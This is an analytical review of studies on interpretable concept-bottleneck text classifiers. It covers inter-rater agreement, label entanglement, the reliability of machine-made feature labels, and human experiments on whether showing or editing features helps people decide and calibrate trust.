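### What a kappa of 0.70 implies

Under certain assumptions, kappa also limits how often each rater can be wrong. Let η be the probability that a rater gives the wrong answer for a text. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − η)² + η². If half the texts have the feature, chance agreement is 1/2, so

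κ = ((1 − η)² + η² − 1/2) / (1/2) = (1 − 2η)²

and therefore

η = (1 − √κ) / 2

With κ = 0.70, the error rate is (1 − 0.837) / 2, or about 8%.

For rarer or more common features, the same error rate produces a lower kappa. If 5% of emails ask for a password, two raters who are each wrong 8% of the time reach a kappa of about 0.31. For a rare feature to pass the test, the error rate must be below 8%, so 8% is the maximum in every case.

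Wang and colleagues use this to estimate how much errors in the feature scores can harm the classifier. A classifier trained on a limited number of texts does somewhat worse than the best possible one, and learning theory gives an upper bound on the difference. These errors multiply that bound by at most 1/(1 − 2η), about 1.20 here. They call the result stylised because it treats each feature separately.

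The calculation assumes that both raters have the same error rate, that they are equally likely to miss a feature and to see one that isn't there, and that their errors are independent. Independence is the most doubtful assumption when the raters are language models. If two models both mistake warnings about passwords for requests for passwords, they will agree on every such email and both be wrong. If they share all their errors, kappa could be 1 at any error rate.

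### The audit with 232 people

Wang and colleagues recruited 232 people through the online platform Prolific to check features from their own method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery, and from Text Bottleneck Models. Of the 232 participants, 194 checked the features for clarity and 38 checked them for label entanglement.

The clarity audit covered two of the ten tasks. Text Bottleneck Models had been more accurate on one, recognising sarcasm, and LLM-assisted Feature Discovery on the other, recognising science and technology news. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of people, and between their majority judgement and the scores used to train the classifier.

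| Task | Comparison | LLM-assisted Feature Discovery | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Person with person | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | Majority of people with the classifier's scores | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | Person with person | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | Majority of people with the classifier's scores | 0.84 | 0.43 |

People agreed much more about the features from LLM-assisted Feature Discovery, although their average agreement scores were just under the required 0.70 and agreement varied widely between features. The majority vote matches the classifier's scores better than people match each other because voting removes many individual mistakes.

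The low figures for Text Bottleneck Models matter to anyone who wants to challenge a decision. If a reviewer applies the definition of "subtle irony" to a text and her answer differs from the model's, she can't tell from the name what the classifier used. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored those features in this comparison. The original version used the stronger GPT-4, which may write clearer definitions.

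The two language models that Wang and colleagues used as raters agreed far more than people did. Across all ten tasks, their average kappa was 0.97 for LLM-assisted Feature Discovery and about 0.20 for Text Bottleneck Models. Much of the 0.97 comes from the pattern-matching features, which automatically count as perfect agreement.

The features that require reading comprehension are a better test. Five of them had enough human ratings for science and technology news, and their average kappa was 0.75 between the models but 0.39 between people. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share blind spots, which would violate the independence assumption. They estimate that the multiplier would then be 1.30 to 1.45 instead of 1.20.

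How the features were selected probably contributes to the gap. A reading-comprehension feature was kept only if the two models agreed about it, whether or not people did. Text Bottleneck Models don't select features for agreement, and on the same task their features showed almost no gap (agreement was 0.42 between models and 0.45 between people).

These numbers also weaken the main result. People agreed less about the five reading-comprehension features (0.39) than about the features of the Text Bottleneck Model (0.45), so the overall advantage on this task must come from the pattern-matching features, such as "contains a final game score", which anyone can easily check. The audit doesn't show that screening by two language models makes harder definitions clearer to people, though five features are too few to rule it out.

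### Features that restate the category

The other 38 people rated every feature from 1 (practically the same as the category) to 5 (independent of it). Each task had at least three raters. LLM-assisted Feature Discovery got the higher average rating on all ten tasks. The difference was largest for world news (2.17 points) and sarcasm (1.93 points).

In four of the ten tasks, all of them news topics, the Text Bottleneck Model had a feature whose correlation with the category exceeded 0.60. The correlation for "Mention of athlete or sports team" was 0.94.

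The two measures disagree about sarcasm. No feature of the Text Bottleneck Model exceeded 0.60 on this task, yet people gave the lowest possible rating to four of its six features: "mock sincerity", "subtle irony", "exaggerated emotional tone" and "emotional inconsistency". This is probably because GPT-4o mini isn't very good at detecting sarcasm. "Mock sincerity" means nearly the same as sarcasm, but if the model often misjudges it, its scores will correlate only moderately with the category. So a correlation can be low because the model scores a feature poorly, as well as because the feature means something different from the category.

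The correlation test can also reject a good feature. In a fraud filter, "links to a forged login page" would correlate strongly with fraud, but it would be a good reason for the verdict. Someone has to read a feature's definition to tell whether it explains the category or only renames it.

### Crowd ratings of CB-LLM features

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* uses the easier kind of test. Crowd workers saw a feature's name and the five texts with the highest scores for it, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they matched:

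| Dataset | CB-LLM with correction | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 4.53 | 2.73 |
| DBpedia (14 types of entry) | 4.13 | 2.13 |
| Average | 4.12 | 2.75 |

Three workers rated each of five features per dataset, so every figure for a single dataset is an average of 15 ratings. The developers picked the features with the strongest scores. The workers saw 20 of the 1,148 features in the four classifiers.

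The paper is inconsistent about the comparison model. The main text describes it as the stand-in for Text Bottleneck Models and C3M, but the appendix on the survey describes a random baseline that pairs each name with randomly chosen texts. If the appendix is right, the ratings show only that the features do better than chance, and they don't show even that for film reviews.

In a second test, workers compared two explanations of the same classification, each listing the five features that contributed most. They preferred the CB-LLM's explanation in 50.0% of cases (27.7% clearly, 22.3% slightly) and the other in 28.6% (14.8% clearly, 13.8% slightly), and rated them equal in 13.8%. These shares add up to only 92.4%, so at least one must be wrong or missing. The test used 20 texts. According to the appendix, the rival explanations were random selections from the same feature list, which makes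 them easy to beat. In a sample question that fits this description, one of the two explanations for a text classified as negative includes "excellent odor removal" and "competitive interest rates".

The developers repeated their removal experiment with "unappetizing food". Deleting this feature changed 370 reviews from negative to positive, and BART classified 313 of them (85%) as implying unappetizing food. As with "overpriced", there is no comparison figure for other negative reviews.

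### How high ratings can coexist with label entanglement

The correction step in CB-LLM training sets a feature's target score to zero for every text outside the feature's category. The paper doesn't test whether this causes label entanglement, so any claim that it does is an inference from the formula.

Suppose 200 of 500 negative reviews and 75 of 500 positive reviews complain about the price. A correct "overpriced" score would be above zero for these 275 reviews, 73% of which are negative. The correction sets the score to zero for the 75 positive reviews, so a target score above zero now reveals with certainty that a review is negative.

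The crowd test can't detect this because workers see only the five reviews with the highest scores. Those would come from the 200 negative reviews that do complain about the price, so workers would give "overpriced" a high rating. They would never see the 75 reviews from satisfied customers who found the place expensive, whose scores should not be zero.

The effect is stronger for the whole feature list. In a two-category dataset, each text's targets can be positive only in the half of the list that belongs to its category. A reader can therefore tell the category from which half contains positive numbers, without reading the feature names. The trained layer only approximates these targets, so its scores won't separate the categories perfectly.

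If the scores partly follow the category, explanations should contain features that suit the category but are untrue of the text. The paper's appendix lists the five largest contributions for three randomly chosen texts from each dataset, and several look like this:

| Text | Some of the five features that contributed most |
|---|---|
| A film review that complains of a "lack of passion or uniqueness" | "Poorly executed voice-over narration", "unimpressive set design", "excessive runtime" |
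| A customer whose haircut went up from $25 to $32 | "Excessive fees", "excessive ads", "no valet service" |
| A favourable review of a Cirque du Soleil show | "Engaging podcasts", "engaging storytelling", "thorough examinations" |
| A report of a baseball game | "Team rankings and standings", "sports science breakthroughs" |

The film review doesn't mention narration, sets or length, so a reader who trusted the explanation would believe three false things about why the review is negative. The only true thing the explanation would tell her is that the review is negative, which she already knew.

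The features still reflect some of what a text is about, though the scores seem to mix this with the text's category. The highest-scoring reviews for "good breakfast options" are about breakfast. One of the top reviews for "clever and unexpected humor" mocks a film for thinking that "knees in the crotch" are funny, so its high score reflects the subject but not the reviewer's opinion. Similarity scores are also imprecise before any correction, so the correction doesn't cause every bad explanation.

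Ranjbar and colleagues measured how closely the features of several classifiers are associated with single categories on AG News, which they call concept-label purity. The CB-LLM scored 0.82, and the others scored between 0.39 and 0.51. The researchers count high purity as an advantage, but under the entanglement test of Wang and colleagues it would be a reason for suspicion. It doesn't prove entanglement, because a feature such as "ball games" belongs with sports news anyway.

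A simple, direct test would be to collect positive reviews that complain about the price and compare their "overpriced" scores in two CB-LLMs, one trained with the correction and one without. If the correction lowers those scores, it has made the feature match its name less closely while making the classifier more accurate.

### Names given after training

Ranjbar and colleagues also used language models to check the names that language models had given to the features of their Gated Concept Adapters. They checked 100 features from each of three classifiers. For each feature, they gave the auditing models its name, its highest-scoring words and phrases, phrases from the opposite end of the scale and some example texts, but no information about the categories.

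Each of three audit passes scored every name from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supported it, how coherent that evidence was and how specific the name was. The strict standard required at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity. The relaxed standard required at least 4 for support and 3 for coherence. A name passed if it met the standard in at least two of the three audits. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

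| Classifier | Passed strict standard | Passed relaxed standard | Agreement on the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 65% | 69% | 0.67 |
| News topics | 68% | 76% | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments | 62% | 69% | 0.47 |
| All | 65% | 71.3% | |

About a third of the names failed the strict standard. Some were merely too narrow, such as "oil" for a feature that also responded to power shortages and an airport collapse. Others were badly wrong, such as "politics" for a feature that responded mainly to sports injuries and football clubs. In the toxicity classifier, a feature whose name included "anti-Muslim sentiment" got its high scores mostly from crude sexual language. A moderator relying on that name would misjudge what the classifier had found in a comment.

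If an explanation of a toxicity verdict lists five features, and each name independently has a 62% chance of being acceptable, there is only about a 9% chance that all five are. The features that matter most may have better names than the rest, but the audit doesn't report whether they do.

The audit is also fairly lenient. The auditors saw the same kind of evidence that the naming models had used, so they checked whether a name summarises the strongest examples, not whether it predicts the feature's scores on new texts. No people took part in the audit. People were less consistent than models on the five reading-comprehension features, and if the gap is as large here, human auditors might accept a rather different set of names.

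### How reliable machine-made feature labels are

Many bottleneck classifiers learn their features from labels that another model has produced. If those labels are wrong, the features will be too. The best way to check the labels is to compare them with those in a dataset where experts have already labelled every feature. Most such datasets contain images. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) used three of them in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They gave the labelling models the experts' feature lists, so any difference from the experts had to come from the labelling.

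Debole and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper gives the precision and recall of three models that process both images and text:

| Labelling model | 200 bird species | Celebrity faces | Computer-drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Grounding DINO's labels for birds nearly matched the experts', but over 80% of the features it reported in the drawn shapes weren't there. The shapes differ in simple ways such as colour, so people would find them easier to label than birds. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models failed because they were trained on images that don't look like artificial drawings. These models are fairly small and old, and current ones would probably do better, but a model that labels one dataset well may still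 label another badly.

Classifiers trained on poor labels could still predict categories well. On the drawn shapes, Label-free CBM reached an F1 of 0.96 for the category, compared with 0.99 for a classifier trained on expert labels, but the AUC of its feature scores was only 0.31, compared with 0.99. On faces, where the task was to tell men from women, it beat the expert-trained classifier on the category (0.99 to 0.95) but did far worse on the features (0.41 to 0.75). Random scores would get an AUC of 0.5, so averages below that are odd. The large differences between the classifiers are more reliable than the exact values.

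These results are relevant to text because Label-free CBM works much like a CB-LLM. Both use similarity scores as training targets, and the CB-LLM's version of cosine similarity comes from Label-free CBM. There is less direct evidence for text, but in experiments by Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT's labels for restaurant reviews did much less damage to the feature scores.

Developers can try to discard unreliable labels. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that most methods treat machine-made labels as certain. Their method uses a separate set of images to set a confidence threshold, and keeps a label only if the labelling model's confidence exceeds it. They prove that, on average, the features kept for new images from the same source will meet three chosen standards: they match the image well compared with the features of other categories,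 cover the candidate features for the image's category, and do not repeat each other.

None of these standards compares a label with a human judgement, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the features are in the image. The method also searches each training image only for features listed under its correct category. Like the correction in CB-LLMs, this lets the category influence the feature labels, which may cause label entanglement.

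Another option is to have experts label a small part of the data. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate each feature of a new image from the expert labels of similar images. The model also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which helps to decide which features the experts should label next. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the images, the feature scores were more accurate than those of classifiers that relied on machine-made labels alone. The experiments used images, but the method needs only a measure of similarity, which language models also provide for text. For a fraud filter with 10,000 training emails, 1% would mean reading 100 emails and checking each one for every feature.

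## Whether people decide better and trust more appropriately

A classifier can have accurate, well-named features without helping the people who use it. Only experiments in which people work with such a model can show whether it helps them, and these experiments measure three outcomes that may not improve together. Some test simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's output. Some test whether people make fewer mistakes, especially when the model is wrong. Others measure trust, either with a questionnaire or by counting how often people agree with the model.

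Only three of the experiments described here used text. Participants had to recognise fraudulent emails, predict how a classifier would label beer reviews and news stories, or assess insurance claims. All three used a small language model as the backbone. The other experiments used photographs, playing cards or apartment listings. None of the experiments tested a classifier that gets its feature scores by prompting a large language model.

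### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

People can get better at predicting a model's output and worse at noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using experiments with 3,800 people and a model of New York apartment prices. The model was a weighted sum, like the final predictor of most bottleneck classifiers. It used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its result. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment shown, so the groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

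The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each of twelve apartments, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting what prices it would give. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than others did, although following it would have helped because its estimates were more accurate than people's own. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who saw only its price.

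The likely reason is information overload. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd apartments nearly eliminated the difference. In another, participants estimated the price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A fraud filter could have users enter their own verdict before it displays anything.

These experiments cover only the second half of a bottleneck classifier, the step from feature scores to a verdict. Floor area is a fact, so participants never had to judge whether a score was right. When scores can be wrong, people have more to check, but noticing a wrong score can also alert them to a wrong verdict.

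### Predicting verdicts on text

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested simulatability on text. Its classifier, ECO-Concept, is built on RoBERTa and learns 20 features without feature labels. Attention to each token is split among the features, and a feature's score is its total attention across the text. A linear layer turns the scores into a category.

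Training favours features that a language model can describe. GPT-4o summarises each feature from the ten texts that activate it most. GPT-4o mini then marks the words in other texts that fit the summary. The training loss grows with the difference between these marks and the feature's attention.

In the test, 24 participants first classified beer reviews or news stories without any explanation. They then saw an explanation of the classifier's decision, predicted its output and rated their confidence. Sun and colleagues compared ECO-Concept with ProtoTEx, another classifier with built-in explanations, and with two post hoc methods, Cockatiel and ConceptSHAP.

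| Explanation | Beer reviews: accuracy | Beer reviews: confidence | News topics: accuracy | News topics: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP (post hoc) | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx (built in) | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel (post hoc) | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept (built in) | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

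Three people judged each of the 20 texts per dataset, so each method's accuracy on a dataset is based on about 60 answers. ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news stories. Leads this small are not evidence that people can predict a model better from a built-in explanation than from a good post hoc one.

The gain over no explanation is larger, but the task was rather easy. Participants had already read and classified the same texts, which may have helped them. The explanation also showed how much each feature contributed to the choice between categories, which nearly reveals the output. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the predictor had to apply an explanation to a new case, which is harder.

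On the beer reviews, every explanation made people more accurate but less confident. Confidence rose only on the news stories, and only by 0.11, although Sun and colleagues write that their explanations increase trust in the model's predictions.

### How many features people can use

An explanation is of little use to people who can't judge its features. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how the number of features affects this. They showed 125 people photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and asked most of them to tick which of 8, 16 or 32 features were present. A program turned the ticks into a weighted sum for each of four categories, and participants chose the category they thought the model had predicted. One group saw example photographs of each category instead of features.

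| Explanation | Features recognised | Model's prediction identified | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 features | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 features | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 features | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the model's actual prediction. Anyone who recognised every feature correctly would therefore have scored 100% in the third column, and the shortfall of about 35 points comes from people's mistakes about the features. Because of those mistakes, the feature explanations did only slightly better than the example photographs, which also took less time. People spent about 1.4 seconds on each feature when there were 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight.

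The participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 features, knowing that the longer ones matched the model more often. Most (82%) wanted 8, 16 or 32 features, and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, which reflects participants' preferences more than their abilities, since recognition had already fallen by over ten points between 8 and 16 features.

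Even the smallest CB-LLM has 208 features. Someone would need about five minutes to check them all at 1.4 seconds each, and looking for a feature in a text probably takes longer than looking for a sofa in a photograph.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that networks often learn the categories more easily than the features. For the bird images, they trained a simple classifier for each feature and compared these classifiers with an existing model that recognises the species. They used a version of average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the right images first. The median score was 65.9% for species and 2.3% for features. Checking features makes sense only if they are easier to judge than the category, and these features were harder, at least for a network.

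### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest experiments on bottleneck classifiers as an aid to decisions. One used their fraud filter, with its six features and a small frozen language model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the backbone. The other used a similar classifier that tells two species of sparrow apart in photographs by six features such as "striped chest". After exclusions, the email experiment had 363 participants and the bird experiment had 342, for a total of 705. The researchers divided them into four groups, which received:

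- no help
- the model's verdict only
- the verdict and six boxes, blue for each feature the model had detected and grey for the others
- the same boxes with the option to click on them, which changed the feature and updated the verdict

Each participant classified ten emails or ten birds and received no feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. The boxes displayed hard scores, but the model computed its verdict from soft ones, so two emails with the same blue boxes could get different verdicts. The researchers told participants this in advance.

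| Help | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and features | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and editable features | 83% | 83% |

In both full samples, people who saw the features did not do significantly better than people who saw only the verdict, whether or not they could edit the features. All three groups did significantly better with emails than people who had no help, but with birds only the two groups that saw features did. The bird result doesn't show that features help more than a verdict alone, because the direct comparison between those groups found no significant difference.

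The email task was somewhat artificial. The researchers removed senders' addresses and the names of people and companies because the filter had no features for them. This kept participants from ignoring the features and judging by the sender. Real users can check who sent an email, so they often have evidence that the filter lacks.

### When the model was wrong

The strongest result in favour of showing features comes from the emails that the filter misclassified. People who saw the features classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). Each participant saw only two such emails, from a pool of six, so the result may depend partly on which emails were used.

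The paper's supplement reports that, on these emails, people who saw the features did not differ significantly from people who had no help. Seeing the features therefore seems to have protected people from a misleading verdict without making them better at detecting fraud. But the group that could also edit the features did not significantly outperform the verdict-only group on these emails, which is hard to explain if seeing the features helped.

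The bird experiment didn't confirm the result. For birds that the model misclassified, the published averages imply that unaided people got roughly 69% right, people who saw only the verdict 55%, people who saw the features 50%, and people who could edit the features 60%. None of these differences was significant, and they give no sign that seeing the features alone helped people catch errors.

The benefit with birds came from cases in which the model was right. Unaided people classified 74% of these cases correctly, compared with 85% in the verdict-only group and about 90% in the two groups with features. Again, the groups with features did not do significantly better than the verdict-only group.

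### Who edited the features

About a third of the people who could edit features never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy in the bird group rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than the verdict-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The researchers base much of their case for interactive features on this result.

But leaving them out undoes the random assignment. The verdict-only group presumably also contained people who made little effort, but nobody could identify them because that group had nothing to click on. The comparison is therefore between the more active members of one group and everyone in the other.

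If the whole group scored 83% and the editors 86%, the people who never edited must have scored about 77%. The group that had the same information but couldn't edit the features scored 82%. The non-editors were probably less careful to begin with, although with only 30 people the gap could also be due to chance.

Bogani and colleagues doubt that self-selection explains everything, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement with emails. In their supplement, however, the exclusion did move the email result in the same direction. The table compares the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in the editing group with those in the verdict-only group.

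| Experiment | Odds ratio, everyone | Odds ratio, without non-editors |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Birds | 1.39 | 1.89 |

The exclusion raised the ratio by over a fifth for emails and about a third for birds. A better test would randomly assign people to a version that makes them confirm or change every feature before they answer.

Other exclusions were also uneven. The researchers dropped 38% of the participants in the bird experiment, nearly all for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the unaided group and 9 in the editing group. Bogani and colleagues suspect that unaided participants overlooked the written checks because their screens normally contained no extra text. If the exclusions left the unaided group unusually attentive, the experiment may understate the classifier's benefit.

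### Which features they changed

People edited wrong features more often than right ones. With emails, they changed 22% of the features that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 9% of those that agreed. With birds, the figures were 33% and 5%.

These percentages also mean that participants left most errors uncorrected. On the filter's full test set, about one feature score in ten was wrong. At that rate, six of the 60 scores for ten emails would be wrong, and a participant would change one or two of them, along with about five of the 54 correct scores. The emails in the experiment probably had a higher share of wrong scores, because the researchers deliberately included more misclassified emails, but many edits must still have replaced a correct score with a wrong one.

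Some of these edits may be reasonable disagreements. When two of the researchers labelled the features of the emails themselves, they initially agreed on 74% of the labels, compared with 90% for the birds. But the filter detected only 7% of the test emails that asked the reader to open an attachment, so the "attachment interaction" box was usually grey when it should have been blue.

In the bird task, people were right 88% of the time when they edited at least one feature and 79% when they edited none. In the email task, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck classifier helps most when the task feels difficult, the features are easy to recognise and people actively use them. Their experiments can't separate these conditions, because the bird task was less familiar, had clearer features and used images instead of text.

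### Corrections by doctors and card players

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing feature scores with their true values, which greatly improved the model's predictions. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people change the scores themselves. In one study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed photographs of skin conditions with the help of a model that used 22 features. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Some had a model that was right 98.9% of the time, and others had one that was right 81.3% of the time. Both studies used only images.

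The doctors made 93 changes to the feature scores, 14 of which altered the model's verdict. The card players made 243, 29 of which altered it. For the doctors and the users of the weaker card model, the scores were usually at least as accurate after the changes as before, but the model's verdicts improved only for the weaker card model. A person who changes two or three scores may not pick the ones with large weights.

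Many of the changes were experiments rather than corrections. Furby and colleagues classify 45 of the doctors' changes and 160 of the card players' as experiments, in which someone moved a slider to a middle value or moved the same slider repeatedly. People made fewer changes as they got used to the model, except where the card model had misread a feature. They may have been learning which features mattered, though boredom could explain some of the decline.

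Card players who saw the features chose the best move more often than those who saw only the recommendation (91.0% against 84.6% with the better model, and 81.4% against 78.1% with the weaker one). These results are more favourable to features than those of Bogani and colleagues, but each group had only 13 people. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Players who changed features were not significantly more accurate than players who didn't.

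### Insurance claims

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, built a bottleneck classifier for judging liability in car accidents. Claims adjusters do this by reading a description of the accident and deciding whether the insured driver is liable, not liable or partly liable. The law restricts which facts they may consider. For example, they may consider that a driver ran a red light, but not the driver's nationality.

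Their system uses BERT and eight features, four for each driver: at fault, not at fault, took defensive action, and took none. Two labelling companies marked sentences that express these features in 2,000 accident descriptions. The system represents each feature by a prototype, which is the average of BERT's representations of the marked sentences. It then compares every sentence of a new description with each prototype:

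similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the sentence and the prototype, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.0001, a close match with d² = 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a poor one with d² = 4 gives 0.22. The feature's score is the similarity of the best-matching sentence, so a user can see which sentence produced it.

Before training, an industry expert set every weight in the final predictor to +1 or −1. Training could change a weight's size but not its sign, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault could never count against liability.

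Kenny and Shah also tested the system on beer reviews, with ten features. "Correct feature" in the table is the share of marked sentences for which the right feature scored highest.

| Version | Insurance: correct category | Insurance: correct feature | Beer: correct category | Beer: correct feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end BERT | 68.7% | – | 84.2% | – |
| Bottleneck, BERT processes each sentence separately | 60.8% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
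| Bottleneck, BERT processes the whole text first | 66.3% | 19.8% | 81.4% | 18.8% |

The second row, the version they recommend, is on average 7.3 points less accurate than the end-to-end model. The third row recovers more than half of that loss on both datasets, but its features match their names much less closely. When BERT processes the whole text first, information about the rest of the accident can enter the representation of each sentence, which looks like leakage. We can't expect the feature scores to be perfect, since even the two companies agreed on only 61.2% of the labels under a fairly generous standard.

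Eight professional adjusters then each assessed eight real descriptions, four of them with the help of the system's verdict and the sentence that had contributed most to it. The adjusters took an average of 110 seconds per description with this help and 123 without it. Their confidence was 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without.

Kenny and Shah conclude that people benefit from the system despite its lower accuracy, but the differences they report are small compared with the variation between adjusters. The only statistically significant result is from a comparison between the five adjusters who were faster with the system and the three who were slower, and sorting people by whether they got faster almost guarantees a difference between the groups.

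The pilot also provides no evidence about catching errors, because the adjusters made only one mistake in 64 decisions. As Kenny and Shah acknowledge, no group saw the verdict without the highlighted sentence, so the pilot cannot show which of the two made a difference.

### Confidence and trust

If features made people appropriately cautious, trust should rise when the model is right and fall when it is wrong. A questionnaire at the end of an experiment can't detect this because it measures trust in the model overall. Bogani and colleagues used one with eight statements, such as "I am wary of the system", and found no significant differences between the three groups that had help, in either the email or the bird task.

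After the researchers excluded people who never edited a feature, the groups differed on one statement. Editors agreed less than the verdict-only group that the system can do the task better than a novice (medians of 3.5 and 4 out of 7 with emails, and 4 and 5 with birds). Using the boxes may have exposed the model's mistakes and lowered people's opinion of it, or people with a low opinion of it may have been more inclined to edit.

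The four email groups didn't differ in how confident they were in their own answers. With birds, people who could edit features were more confident than people without help (a median of 4 against 3, on a scale from 0 to 6), but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the verdict.

Wrong features can also make people reject a correct verdict. In an exploratory analysis of the birds that the model classified correctly, people who could only look at the features had 28% lower odds of following the model for each wrong feature. Wrong features did not lower the odds for people who could edit the features. Only the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), and no bird had more than two wrong features. The difference is still plausible, because someone who fixes a wrong feature may find that the verdict stays the same.

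Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. In blackjack, people agreed with it 86.7% of the time when they had changed a feature and 77.1% when they hadn't. Since changing features did not make people significantly more accurate, the researchers warn that it may lead them to trust the model too much.

The doctors showed the opposite pattern. When they changed no features, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was correct on only 70% of the photographs. When they changed any, they had agreed with its original verdict only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing features helps experts trust the model about as much as its accuracy warrants. But a doctor who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to change features, and the model may have been correct more often on the photographs that the doctors left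 alone.
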